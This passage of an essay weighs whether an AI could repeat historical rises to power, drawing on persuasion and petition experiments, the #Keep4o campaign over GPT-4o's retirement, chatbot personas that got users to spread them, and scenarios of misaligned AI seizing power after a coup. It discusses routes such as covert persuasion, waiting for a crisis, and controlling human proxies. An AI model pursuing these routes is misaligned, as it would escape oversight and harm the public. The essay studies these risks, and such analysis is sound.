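Covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A broader three-question measure, however, showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

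Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations in the covert group, and 40 percent of its members never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But even people who did encounter the arguments were not persuaded much, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it after the study.

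The chatbot had instructions to be restrained and pushed only one policy, so the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what AI could do. But it suggests that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The Nazis had a similar problem, since their speeches mostly reached people who had chosen to come.

### From a signature to a movement

Political founders needed people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, respectively.

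Giving people information about the issue changed their minds more than any other method, but it was the least effective at getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, the Bolsheviks in 1917 mostly organized people who already wanted peace and land. An AI might therefore help a movement more by mobilizing sympathizers than by converting opponents.

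Signing something takes a minute and costs nothing, whereas members of the underground parties paid dues, hid leaflets and risked prison, often for years, and recruited others who did the same. No experiment has tested whether an AI can get strangers to do that. They would have to trust one another as well as the AI, and keep working together when the work became dull or dangerous.

The nearest real example is #Keep4o, a campaign to save a chatbot. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT for most users. Many users protested, and the company restored the model within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. In about 27 percent, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in about 13 percent, they described depending on it for work or other tasks. Users' rights were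 more likely to come up in complaints about losing the choice of model, which suggests that the forced change helped turn private disappointment into a shared cause.

The campaign lasted much longer than the first protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Posting peaked around February 13, when OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT, and then declined. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some supporters were still campaigning in October, and that one had published a proposal for OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

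People can evidently become attached enough to an AI to keep a campaign going for more than a year. But the posts came from only 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and the campaign failed to prevent GPT-4o's final retirement. There is also no good evidence that GPT-4o organized the campaign. Users organized it themselves, much as Luther's readers spread his ideas without his direction.

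*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post, describes cases in which chatbots seem to have played a more active part by taking on "personas" that persuaded users to promote the personas' interests and "awaken" more of them. The post adds that only a minority of the users became psychotic and that many cases were fairly harmless. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats people with "AI psychosis" as proof that existing systems can make some humans act for them. The cases suggest that some people are very susceptible to this kind of persuasion. But people who have lost touch with reality usually make poor organizers, and a collection of striking cases can't show how common such cases are.

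### Would society push back?

Premise 3 is that someone can repeat these rises on purpose. The friend quoted in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubted this because power works somewhat like an efficient market. In such a market, traders quickly buy anything that is too cheap, so easy profits don't last. Similarly, if a new method made it easy to gain power, rivals would copy it and governments would guard against it.

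Authorities have often reacted this way. Bavaria barred Hitler from speaking in 1925, and Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election twelve days after Georgescu came first. Ordinary people can react too, as the users who noticed a bias in their chatbot did. But reactions can be slow or mistaken. Bavaria lifted its ban after two years, and Papen responded to Hitler's popularity by helping him become chancellor. The post accepts that there has been something like an efficient market for power, but argues that political geniuses have beaten it in times of crisis.

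Rivals could also use AI. If every party had an equally persuasive system, much of the persuasion might cancel out, as advertising by competing companies often does. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the systems, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. That would be dangerous if a supplier's model was misaligned, because competition between its customers would not correct the misalignment.

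*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the objection about luck partly by saying that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. Waiting may be harder for an AI than this suggests. The Bolsheviks waited fourteen years, but GPT-4o spent only 641 days in ChatGPT, by Wu's count. At that rate, a company would replace its model several times in fourteen years. An AI could therefore wait as long as Lenin did only if it remained in use or if later models shared its aims, as they do in *AI 2027*. Backing many human proxies would not shorten the wait if they all needed the same crisis.

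### What an AI lacks, and what it might not need

An AI can't legally hold office, command troops or own a newspaper. Hitler could become chancellor himself, but an AI would need a person to hold office for it and keep obeying it. In three historical cases, backers failed to control the people they backed. Papen expected to control Hitler, but by August 1934 he had lost his post and Hitler's men had murdered two of his aides. Germany helped Lenin reach Russia, and his government was soon urging German soldiers to revolt. Pizarro ruled through an emperor named Manco Inca, who escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, as Kokotajlo recounts.

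A proxy who gains office also gains police, money and other advisers. An AI could keep some hold over him if he depended on it for information or for running the government. Papen had nothing like that to offer Hitler. But the AI could still lose its hold, particularly if the proxy could get a similar AI from another company.

An AI on a company's servers is also easier to watch than a party agitator in a barracks. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it. The tsar's police had to rely on informers but still learned a great deal about the Bolsheviks.

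However, an AI could hold many more conversations at once than a person can. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a top human expert, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Copies of one system might also disagree less than the members of Lenin's Central Committee did, though nobody has tested this at close to the scale of a political party.

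The largest difference may be that an AI could eventually do without followers. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse, as the tsar's garrison and many of Kornilov's soldiers did in 1917. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Their main concern is a head of state or company executive who uses obedient AI to seize power. They add that if such a person unknowingly relied on misaligned systems, those systems might take power for themselves after the coup.

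Their scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and governments or armies that have come to depend on it. The historical comparison is also less relevant to this scenario, because a ruler with an army of machines would not need to win over soldiers the way Lenin had to win over the Petrograd garrison. The founders' methods would matter mainly before such an army existed, while people still had to decide whether to build it and who would control it.
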